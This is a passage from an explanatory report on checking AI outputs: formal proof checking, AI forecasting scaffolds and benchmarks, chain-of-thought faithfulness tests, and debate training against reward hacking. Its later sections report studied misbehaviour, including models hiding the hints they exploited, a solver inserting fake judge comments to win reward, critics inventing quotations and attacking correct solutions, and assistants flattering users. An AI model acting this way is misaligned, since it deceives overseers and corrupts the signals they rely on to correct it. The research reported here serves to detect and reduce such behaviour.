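The base-rate calculation predicts roughly this result when few answers are right to begin with. The result doesn't give the checker's error rate on wrong proofs, because calculating that also requires the number of wrong proofs it rejected. The 50 answers to the wrong question show that models can also misread problems that aren't written in a formal language. In some of them, the model had interpreted the problem in a way that made it trivial.

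AI models can still be very useful for finding errors in proofs. The day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page, human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). A reported error is easier to act on than an approval, because a mathematician can check whether the step on that page fails. If a model reports no errors in 940 pages, someone still has to read them or translate them into Lean.

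## Do scaffolds improve forecasts of future events?

Scaffolds improve forecasts, mainly by letting a model search for recent news. Averaging several forecasts also helps, as does correcting for the model's tendency to produce overly cautious ones. By the end of 2026, the best scaffolded systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-term questions.

### Why the future is a good test

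When a test's answers are already known, the model may have seen them in training. Nobody yet knows the answer to a question about next month, so the model can't have memorised it or find it on a web page. The outcome later settles the question, however persuasive the forecaster's reasoning was.

Testing forecasts of future events means waiting for the outcomes, so many researchers run backtests. They ask the model about events that have already happened and try to limit it to what people knew on some earlier date. A single article published after that date can invalidate the test if it appears in the search results.

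A forecaster usually gives a probability, so a single outcome rarely proves a forecast right or wrong. The standard measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over many questions:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80% forecast of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

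Exaggeration makes the score worse. If the true chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.21 on average, one who says 90% scores 0.25, and one who says 100% scores 0.30. Even an ideal forecaster can't average zero when events are uncertain. Some events are easier to predict than others, so scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare.

### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents research the same question separately. Each decides what to search for, reads the results and searches again, then gives a probability. A supervisor model reads their reasoning, lists where they disagree, such as on how often similar events have happened before, and runs new searches to settle those disagreements. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor is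 highly confident in it, and otherwise uses the average of the ten forecasts.

Averaging works because the Brier score of the average forecast is never worse than the average score of the individual forecasts. If two runs give forecasts of 60% and 90% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, or 0.085 on average. The average forecast, 75%, scores 0.0625, which is better. If the event doesn't happen, the average forecast scores 0.5625, and the two runs score 0.585 on average.

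The last step is a recalibration called Platt scaling, which corrects a tendency of language models to stay too close to 50%. The program converts the probability to odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and raises the odds to a fixed power:

new odds = (old odds)^√3

The correction changes a forecast of 60% to 67% and one of 85% to 95%, and leaves 50% unchanged. It makes a forecast worse if it was on the wrong side of 50%, so it helps only a forecaster whose forecasts are usually on the right side but too close to 50%.

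Alur and colleagues tested these parts on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that also has forecasts by people.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.118 to 0.120 |
| Model reads ten forecasts and picks one | 0.119 |
| Model reads ten forecasts and writes its own | 0.117 |
| Average of ten forecasts | 0.114 |
| Supervisor that searches to settle disagreements | 0.113 |
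| Average of ten forecasts, recalibrated | 0.108 |

A model that only read the ten forecasts did worse than their average because it gave too much weight to unusual opinions. The supervisor beat the average only when it could look things up, which fits the earlier results on self-correction. Recalibration brought the largest gain after averaging. The full system and the recalibrated average both scored 0.108, so it is unclear how much the supervisor contributed.

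On the same questions, the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with a record of predicting events more accurately than crowds do, scored 0.111. The difference between this score and the AI system's was too small to distinguish from chance.

The system did worse against busy prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays a dollar and costs 37 cents implies a chance of about 37%. On 322 market questions, each asked on five dates, the system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111. An average of the two that gave the system a third of the weight scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the price did not.

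The clearest evidence that search helps comes from a live test, in which leaks were impossible. On 64 questions that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it (lower is better). Without search, it was less accurate than a constant forecast of 50%. The market scored 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to show that the system with search was better than the market.

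Earlier studies found that search hardly helped. Alur and colleagues say this is because those studies used a few fixed searches instead of letting the model follow up on what it found, and often gave the model the market price, which already reflects much of the news. On 76 market questions, giving the price to a model without search closed about 42% of the performance gap between it and a model with search.

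The backtests leaked a little, because even a harmless query such as "Google stock price analysis" can return an article that gives the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results revealed something from after the cutoff date. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had raised at least five warnings, the score changed only from 0.1159 to 0.1166.

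### AuditForecast and the arithmetic of evidence

Most forecasting agents collect evidence, discuss it in prose and then write down a number without showing how the discussion led to it. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuditForecast, a scaffold designed to make that step explicit.

The model first looks for a quantitative method that suits the question, such as a formula for how far a share price usually moves in a day. It searches for the inputs and calculates a base probability. Then it looks for relevant facts that the formula leaves out, and gives each a multiplier. A multiplier of 2 means that the evidence is twice as likely to appear if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. The program combines them by a fixed rule:

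final odds = base odds × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × …

final probability = final odds ÷ (1 + final odds)

Suppose the base probability is 30%. The odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. One factor with a multiplier of 2 raises them to 0.86, a probability of about 46%. Now suppose the model finds a company's sales report and a newspaper article based on the same report, and counts each as a separate factor of 2. The odds rise to 1.71 and the probability to about 63%, although the article added no new evidence.

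To avoid counting the same evidence twice, AuditForecast makes the model merge factors that share a cause and drop any that the base probability already includes. In a test on 37 questions, removing the check for shared causes worsened the Brier score from 0.076 to 0.082. Letting the model combine the factors in prose worsened it by almost the same amount, also to 0.082. The sample is small, but the theory predicts that both changes would worsen the score.

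One published forecast was about whether Apple shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The overnight price was $296.71. From the typical size of daily movements, the model calculated a 23.6% chance. It then adjusted this for three factors: weak stock index futures (0.85), repeated failures to stay above $300 in previous days (0.78), and good company results (1.12). The final probability was 18.6%, and the shares closed below $300. Three research agents that wrote longer prose reports gave 75%, 45% and 43%.

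A reader can see which number to dispute in such a forecast, but the multipliers are still the model's guesses. When Cao and colleagues had another model compare factors in stock forecasts with what later happened, it judged that 73% of the factors pointed in the right direction. Overstated factors were much more common than understated ones.

The main experiment compared AuditForecast with an ordinary search agent and with prices on Polymarket and Kalshi, two prediction markets. The table gives Brier scores.

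| Model and market | Search agent | Market price | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.123 |
| GPT-5.4, Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.087 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Polymarket | 0.139 | 0.149 | 0.127 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Kalshi | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Polymarket | 0.160 | 0.162 | 0.142 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kalshi | 0.170 | 0.117 | 0.128 |

AuditForecast beat the search agent in all six comparisons and the market in four. At the reasoning settings used for GPT-5.4, the scaffold ran fewer searches than the search agent, so more searching doesn't explain the gain.

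The results are weaker evidence about forecasting in general than the number of questions suggests. Every question closed within a week, and many concerned share prices, for which good formulas exist. On 369 questions about whether some value would pass a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and adding the factors improved this only to 0.094. For share prices, even a textbook formula using past price movements beat Polymarket, so the market seems to have been a weak benchmark there. Many of the questions also depended on the same events. News of a ceasefire with Iran lifted most of the shares in the test on one day in April, so forecasts for that day did not succeed or fail independently.

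### FABench: what search adds and where it misleads

FABench covers a wider range of subjects. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked eight recent models 287 questions about finance, politics, health, sports and other subjects, as of 1 July 2026. The agents could search the live web and an archive of pages saved before that date. Another model, which saw neither the question nor the answer, withheld live pages that contained information from after that date.

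The results use the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, search improved all eight models, by 3.4 points on average. GPT-6 Astra rose from 54.3 to 58.4, the highest score, and Kimi K3 rose from 51.4 to 57.2. Models that read more pages tended to gain more. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, at 55.0, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points.

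Leaks can't explain most of this improvement, because the archive held only pages saved before the forecast date and produced about four-fifths of the gain on its own. Giving the agents both the archive and the web did not clearly improve on giving them one. For six of the eight models, the average of a forecast made from the archive and one made from the web was at least as accurate as a single forecast made using both.

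For 54 of the questions, Wang and colleagues could compare the agents' forecasts with Polymarket prices from just before the forecast date. Without search, every model was less accurate than the market. With search, six of the eight came within three points of the market's score, and the best three scored slightly above it. Of the 33 questions taken directly from Polymarket, half had attracted less than about $10,400 in trades over their lifetime. Markets with so little trading are probably easier to match than busy ones, so matching them is weaker evidence of accuracy.

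Even the best agents were far from perfect forecasters. On 76 questions, about a quarter of the total, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, whether or not they could search. On 28 of these, no model beat 50%.

That figure sounds worse than it is. A forecast scores worse than 50% whenever it is on the wrong side of 50%, and this happens to good forecasters too. Someone who correctly gives a 75% chance to each of 100 events will be on the wrong side about 25 times. To find out whether the agents had reasoned badly, Wang and colleagues read the research records for eight questions and described three kinds of error:

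- **Preferring a specific rumour to a newer official statement.** The question was whether India would launch an uncrewed test flight of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by 15 September. Two models found a launch window that people had passed on through social media, and trusted it over the programme head's more recent statement that the launch would come at the end of the year or later. There was no launch by the deadline.
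- **Following a consensus that turned out to be wrong.** Models gave a 72% to 99% chance that Disney's new *Moana* film would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. Published forecasts all pointed too high, and the film took $43.1 million.
- **Applying correct evidence to the wrong case.** Asked whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September, models found that a gold coin would take months to produce. They applied this to every Trump coin and missed a $1 coin that the Mint released on a fast track.

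The rumour and the coin are clear mistakes, and a scaffold could address them by checking who made a statement, when, and about what. The film is a harder case. If every available source is wrong in the same direction, reading the sources more carefully can't help, and ten agents that read them will agree on the wrong answer.

Search corrected the models' forecasts on 41 questions and misled the models on 11. In one case where search helped, models without it gave a 60% to 83% chance that the Bank of Korea would leave its interest rate unchanged, because the bank had held the rate many times in a row. With search, they found that the bank's committee had split at its last vote and that inflation was rising. They then all put the chance of no change at 30% or less, and the bank raised the rate.

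### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In an earlier post, the institute had projected parity for November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, uses a scaffold that splits each question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning before giving a final probability. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also reached the superforecasters' range.

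ForecastBench has two kinds of question. It generates dataset questions automatically from records such as share prices and economic statistics. It takes market questions from forecasting platforms, and these more often concern one-off events. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions by May, and Cassi's system was the first to rank above them on market questions.

"Indistinguishable" means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. The institute said its results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also warned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so comparisons with current systems become less reliable over time.

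Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* made that warning its main objection. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update. Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams beat individuals, and says that discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters work.

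The people and the newest AI systems also answered different questions. To compare them on market questions, the institute measures the gap between each forecaster's Brier score and that of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. By August, superforecasters had beaten the price by 0.017 and Cassi's system by 0.022. Comparing these margins assumes that the market was equally hard to beat in 2024 and 2026.

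Good Judgment's other objection was that AI systems might be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows participants a market price for each market question, so a system could score well by repeating it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment also described a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

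According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis, a forecaster who submitted the market price they were shown would score about 70.9 on the Brier Index for market questions. Of 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than that. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying the price unchanged.

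On 11 August, however, Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Copying the price shown can't explain either score. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% was "about right". The objection therefore applies to most of the leaderboard but not to Cassi's system, although it may have looked up a newer price.

Dominus also tested 527 forecasters against the more accurate price from the due date, which was ten days newer than the one they had seen. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have clearly beaten it if tested alone. Testing each alone is reasonable because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

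### Later contests between people and bots

Contests run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid the problem of the old human baseline because ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus chooses the bots by their results on other questions and hides the professionals' forecasts from them. The professionals can read and discuss one another's forecasts, which partly addresses Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone.

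For a question that resolves yes, the score is:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the bots and the professionals tied, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. On yes-or-no questions, that corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for example 49% instead of 60%. In spring 2026, the bots scored −1.25.

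*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the newest gap as −0.26, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Good Judgment's claim in July that professionals were winning these contests "by a large margin" was true of 2025 but not of either 2026 contest.

The professionals still had an advantage as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer contest. Combining bots helped only up to a point, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1, much worse than the best ten bots.

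Other contests also suggest that AI and human forecasters are close. De Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August. He works with Preseen, a company that makes such bots, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people. In November, Alexander (2026) went further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. The Metaculus results support the claim that AI equals top humans, but they don't show a clear AI lead.

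It is harder to say how much of this progress comes from scaffolds. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus's best bot with a single fixed prompt came second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best such bot came 18th out of 173, behind bots with more elaborate scaffolds. But many of the leading bots also used newer models, so the drop in rank may not be due to scaffolds alone. A Metaculus survey of bot makers also credits scaffolding choices, and Alexander estimates that plain models are about six months behind specialised systems.

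People also disagree about whether AI will overtake human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that much of the remaining error comes from chance, and that people are already near the limit of possible accuracy. A tie in 2026 fits their view, but it would also occur if AI systems had just reached the human level and were still improving.

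### Questions these contests leave out

In most of the contests, entrants predict whether a named event will happen by a date a few weeks or months away. But decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. Alexander reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

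Even a good conditional forecast may not identify a cause. A bad economy might help the opposition win an election and then continue after it, so the opposition's victory would predict a bad economy without causing it. Nobody can rerun a real election to check, so the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

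Progress in AI itself has also been hard to predict. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Alexander says this forecast was too low and that forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year.

Researchers can't check forecasts of events decades away against outcomes in time to correct the forecaster. They can still check whether the forecasts contradict one another, but consistent forecasts can all be wrong.

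## Can a model satisfy its checker without being right?

A model can satisfy its checker without being right, and this becomes more likely when developers train the model on the checker's verdicts. The steps it writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer. A model trained against a judge can also get better at fooling the judge instead of solving problems. In one large experiment, training a critic alongside the model reduced this, but the critic learned to mislead the judge too.

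### Are the written steps the real ones?

A checker has access only to the text a model writes, not the computation that produced it. This doesn't matter for a formal proof, but it does when a judge reads a model's reasons to decide whether to trust a conclusion the judge can't check directly.

Outcome supervision rewards a model for correct final answers, while process supervision rewards it for sound steps. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes makes a mistake but still gets the correct answer, 1/4. Outcome supervision would reward this mistake, but process supervision would not. Process supervision can also reward good work on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, which is why Ought favoured it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites experiments by Lightman and colleagues in which process supervision worked better than outcome supervision for mathematical reasoning.

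Process supervision assumes that the written steps are the ones that led to the answer. Suppose a model ranks job applicants partly by their names and then gives three sensible reasons about their experience. A grader who approves each reason teaches the model to write sensible reasons, but the names still affect the ranking. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study in which models justified answers that were biased against certain demographic groups without mentioning the bias.

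Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers can sometimes trace a single answer through a model's internal activity, but this is slow. In most studies, they instead plant a hint or edit a reasoning step and see whether the answer changes.

### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers first record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. They then ask again with an extra line, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an option that the model didn't choose. This example comes from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it:

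faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hint

If 30 of 100 answers switch and 12 of those 30 mention the professor, the rate is 40%. The rate excludes the 70 answers that didn't switch.

Chen and colleagues (2025) ran such tests with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a longer explanation is not a sign of a more faithful one. Young repeated the tests on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found acknowledgement rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. When the hint appealed to what the user seemed to believe, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time.

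These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. Young cites a comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 changed answers produced overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That difference is too small to explain the range across models, but a gap of five or ten points between two models may mean little.

Which text the judge reads also matters. A keyword search in Young's data found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' long working notes but in only about 28.6% of the answers that followed. A judge who sees only the answer would miss most of them.

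A model's stated reasoning seems to be least faithful in the cases where a checker most relies on it. Young describes another experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time. In a separate study of logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

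*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder at option C and find good reasons for it, which then produce its answer. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. Hint tests therefore measure whether a model discloses the hint, which is only part of faithfulness. A judge would still want to know that a model changed its answer after seeing the professor's opinion.

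### Editing a step

The second kind of test checks whether the answer depends on the written steps. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a small model had solved correctly in at least three steps. They put a mistake into one step, for instance by changing a 2 to a 7. Then they deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model.

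| Type of question | Model's normal accuracy | Planted mistake led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary-school mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General and academic knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the primary-school problems, the model usually continued with the correct working and didn't mention the mistake. This is good for accuracy, but it means the written steps had little effect on the answer. A grader who found a bad step in such a solution would learn almost nothing about whether the answer was wrong.

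The three rows aren't quite comparable, because the mistakes in the mathematics problems were wrong numbers and the others were false statements. Jia and Mu therefore swapped the two types of mistake. False statements in the primary-school problems led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, while wrong numbers in harder arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. So difficulty explains far more than the type of mistake does. A second small model showed the same pattern. In a third, trained on a reasoning model's examples, mistakes led to wrong answers less often.

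The test shows whether the answer depends on the text, but the text could still leave out other influences. Even so, the test suggests that process supervision is more reliable on problems hard enough for the model to need its written steps. Fewer problems meet that condition as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pre-training. Training can also make the remaining reasoning less informative, for example when a grader's reward accidentally depends on it, as *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes.

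### Scaffolds that make the steps count

A scaffold can force the answer to depend on the steps by controlling what the model reads at each one. In 2023 Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried this on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. In the version that separated the steps most, the model wrote sub-questions, then answered each one in a fresh context that left out the original question, including any misleading suggestion from the user. A final call to the model then combined the answers.

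| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after a planted mistake | Accuracy lost to a misleading suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 11.3 points |
| Sub-questions answered in one prompt | 85.6% | 28.7% | 16.0 points |
| Sub-questions answered separately | 81.8% | 33.6% | 3.6 points |

Answering the sub-questions in separate calls made the reasoning more faithful on both measures but lowered accuracy by about four points. When the model wrote and answered them in a single prompt, its answer depended more on the steps, but the misleading suggestion biased it even more than in ordinary reasoning. Hiding the suggestion, rather than using a question-and-answer format, was therefore what reduced the bias. The final call still included the original question, so the model could ignore the sub-answers.

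*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) studied that last step. The researchers had models fill in a structured form before giving a verdict. In one task, the form was a marking scheme for a chemistry answer, with a true-or-false entry and a number of points for each item. The grade was the sum of the points. The researchers then changed some entries and asked for the grade again. A model that used the form should have changed the grade to match.

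The models' verdicts often didn't match the form after it was edited. On three of the four tasks, the share of cases in which the verdict matched the form fell by about 18 to 23 percentage points when the researchers also required a match after the edit. The largest model tested, Qwen3-235B, did worst at tracing what a short program does. Its answer matched its own trace 74% of the time, but matched both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. It could apparently work out the result from the program without using the trace. Telling two of the models that the form took priority over everything else helped only slightly and inconsistently.

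Having a program calculate the verdict from the form worked much better, and the gap fell below three points for most of the models and tasks. AuditForecast and FineVerify divide the work in the same way. Part of the improvement came from removing some models' mistakes in adding up the form, rather than bias. The program can't check whether the entries are true, so a model that favours a conclusion could still fill in the form to suit it.

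### How a score can rise while accuracy falls

All of these tests concern a finished model. Training against a checker adds another problem, because the model can learn to produce answers that the checker wrongly accepts. This is called reward hacking, and it is like writing a program that passes weak tests without doing its job.

The judge in the earlier example accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time, the judge approves 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones in every 100, for a score of 66%. If training then makes the model's wrong answers persuasive enough that the judge accepts 80% of them, while the model's accuracy falls to 55%, the judge approves 49.5 right answers and 36 wrong ones, for a score of 85.5%.

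A developer who measured the judge's error rates before training and used them to correct the new score would estimate the model's accuracy at 92.5%. But those error rates no longer apply, even though the judge is the same, because training changed the answers it grades. The developer would have to measure them again during training, on questions with known answers.

One way to follow the damage is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares a judge's verdicts with the truth:

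judge correlation = (right accepted × wrong rejected − wrong accepted × right rejected) ÷ √(all accepted × all rejected × all right × all wrong)

This measure is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the example, it falls from 0.62 to 0.14 while the score rises by almost 20 points.

### Training against a judge, with and without a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in a real training run, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's verdict supplies the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that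 level and soon passed it, so the judge was then weaker than the model it supervised.

The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement. In the baseline, the judge read each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. Rewards kept rising, but accuracy rose at first and then declined, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily.

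The model satisfied the judge partly by inserting comments into its solutions in which it posed as the judge or as a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The model also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

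In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the problem and the solution and wrote a short critique. The judge read everything before voting. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training improved the model in both roles. Earlier attempts to train debaters had not significantly improved judges' accuracy, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which reported the first success. In that study, a debater could be assigned the wrong answer, whereas here the solver chose its own.

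With the critic, the judge's correlation with the truth stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of declining. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% for the baseline. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

The difference between the peaks is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's 99.9% probability suggests. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the figure too high. They also compared four debate runs with three baseline runs and only one run on true answers. The levelling off matters more in practice, because finding the baseline's peak requires the correct answers, and a developer who had those would train on them directly. But slower training could explain part of the stability, since debate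 used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted only half of each batch to the solver's answers.

Other ways of helping the judge failed. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking. So did asking the solver to write its work in short numbered steps, which also lowered peak accuracy. The second result suggests that easily checked steps are not enough on their own, although the format may have interfered with the solver's mathematics.

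A critic helped more when the judge was weaker. When the judge was not allowed to reason and had to reply in under 50 words, the solver quickly fooled it with remarks such as "The judge is convinced". A critique slowed this, and a rebuttal from the solver slowed it further. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critique alone. The rebuttal did not help with the normal judge.

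### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic could also hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because length swayed the judge. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these runs. The critic also had the advantage of moving second, since it could adapt its attack to the solution while the solver had to prepare for any attack.

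The reward scheme would lead one to expect a collapse. The solver learns from the difference in reward between its right and wrong solutions. Suppose that without a critic the judge gives right solutions 0.9 on average and persuasive wrong ones 0.8, so being right earns only 0.1 more. If a critic attacks everything, but its attacks on wrong solutions are more convincing, the averages might drop to 0.6 and 0.2. The judge then rejects more right solutions, but being right earns 0.4 more. But if the critic wins every time, both averages are close to zero and the solver has almost no incentive to be right.

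Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept the game balanced, but they didn't make the critic honest. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out steps that were really missing, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Reward also overrode the solver's instructions. When the researchers told it to give wrong answers, it learned to solve the problems anyway.

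Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest critic in principle. They compare its role to that of a lawyer who argues one side whatever the facts, since developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver. But they worry that a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake, and that the judge would then reward the flawed solution.

The judge is also hard to persuade of the truth. In another test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict.

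### Why another team's critics fooled the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained solvers and critics on mathematics in a similar way, with a less reassuring result. Their solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh, emotive language, and a weak judge increasingly accepted its criticisms. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution and then condemned it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

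Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how hard the problems were. The model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems before training, and solutions were easy to judge. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which artificially weakened it. Their own problems left plenty of room to improve at both solving and criticising. The explanation is plausible, because a critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real mistakes to report and can otherwise win only by inventing them.

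No experiment has tested it, though, and the two studies also differed in their models, judges and training methods. Kenton and colleagues' critics took over when they had no word limit, even on the harder problems, so the word limit may explain as much as the difficulty does.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic has to be trained. Kenton and colleagues found that untrained critics did no better than the baseline, and concluded that the critic must improve along with the solver. They also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who simulated training by generating many solutions and keeping those the judge rated highest. Adding a critic improved accuracy in that setup, but optimising the critic added little. Selecting among sampled solutions puts much less optimisation pressure on the judge than a long training run does, so an untrained critic may be enough for selection but not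 for training.

### When the judge is a person

Human judges can be fooled in the same way. Developers have long trained chatbots on human approval, and Kenton and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2025) showing that this can reward convincing but factually wrong answers. In the earlier calculation, the share of wrong answers that people accept rises, even though they are no less careful than before. Young cites a related result on flattery, in which five leading assistants trained on human feedback consistently moved towards the answer the user suggested.

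Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that enough training against any fixed source of reward, even a highly intelligent judge, will lead a model to exploit its flaws unless something in the training process counteracts this. In every setup they tried, a solver trained without a critic learned to hack the judge. Those setups all used a small model as the judge and tested only mathematics, so the claim about much stronger judges is still a guess.

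Mathematics may also be a favourable case for the critic, because an error in a calculation is objective and a critic can point to it in a sentence. Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjects without such clear errors, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

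## What can be checked where no outcome or proof settles the question?

When no outcome or proof will settle a question, people can still check whether a model's answer contradicts its other answers, whether its beliefs shift in a predictable direction, and whether it has the facts right. Each check can expose a mistake, but an answer that passes all of them can still be false.

Philosophy has many questions that no outcome or proof settles, such as whether a computer program could be conscious. So does long-range strategy, because a government choosing a policy for the next 50 years can't wait to see how it turns out, and never learns what a different policy would have done. In medicine, a reviewer may have to decide what a dozen conflicting trials show together. Conceptual research, which looks for better ways to think about a problem, is harder still, because a new distinction can feel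 helpful without being correct.

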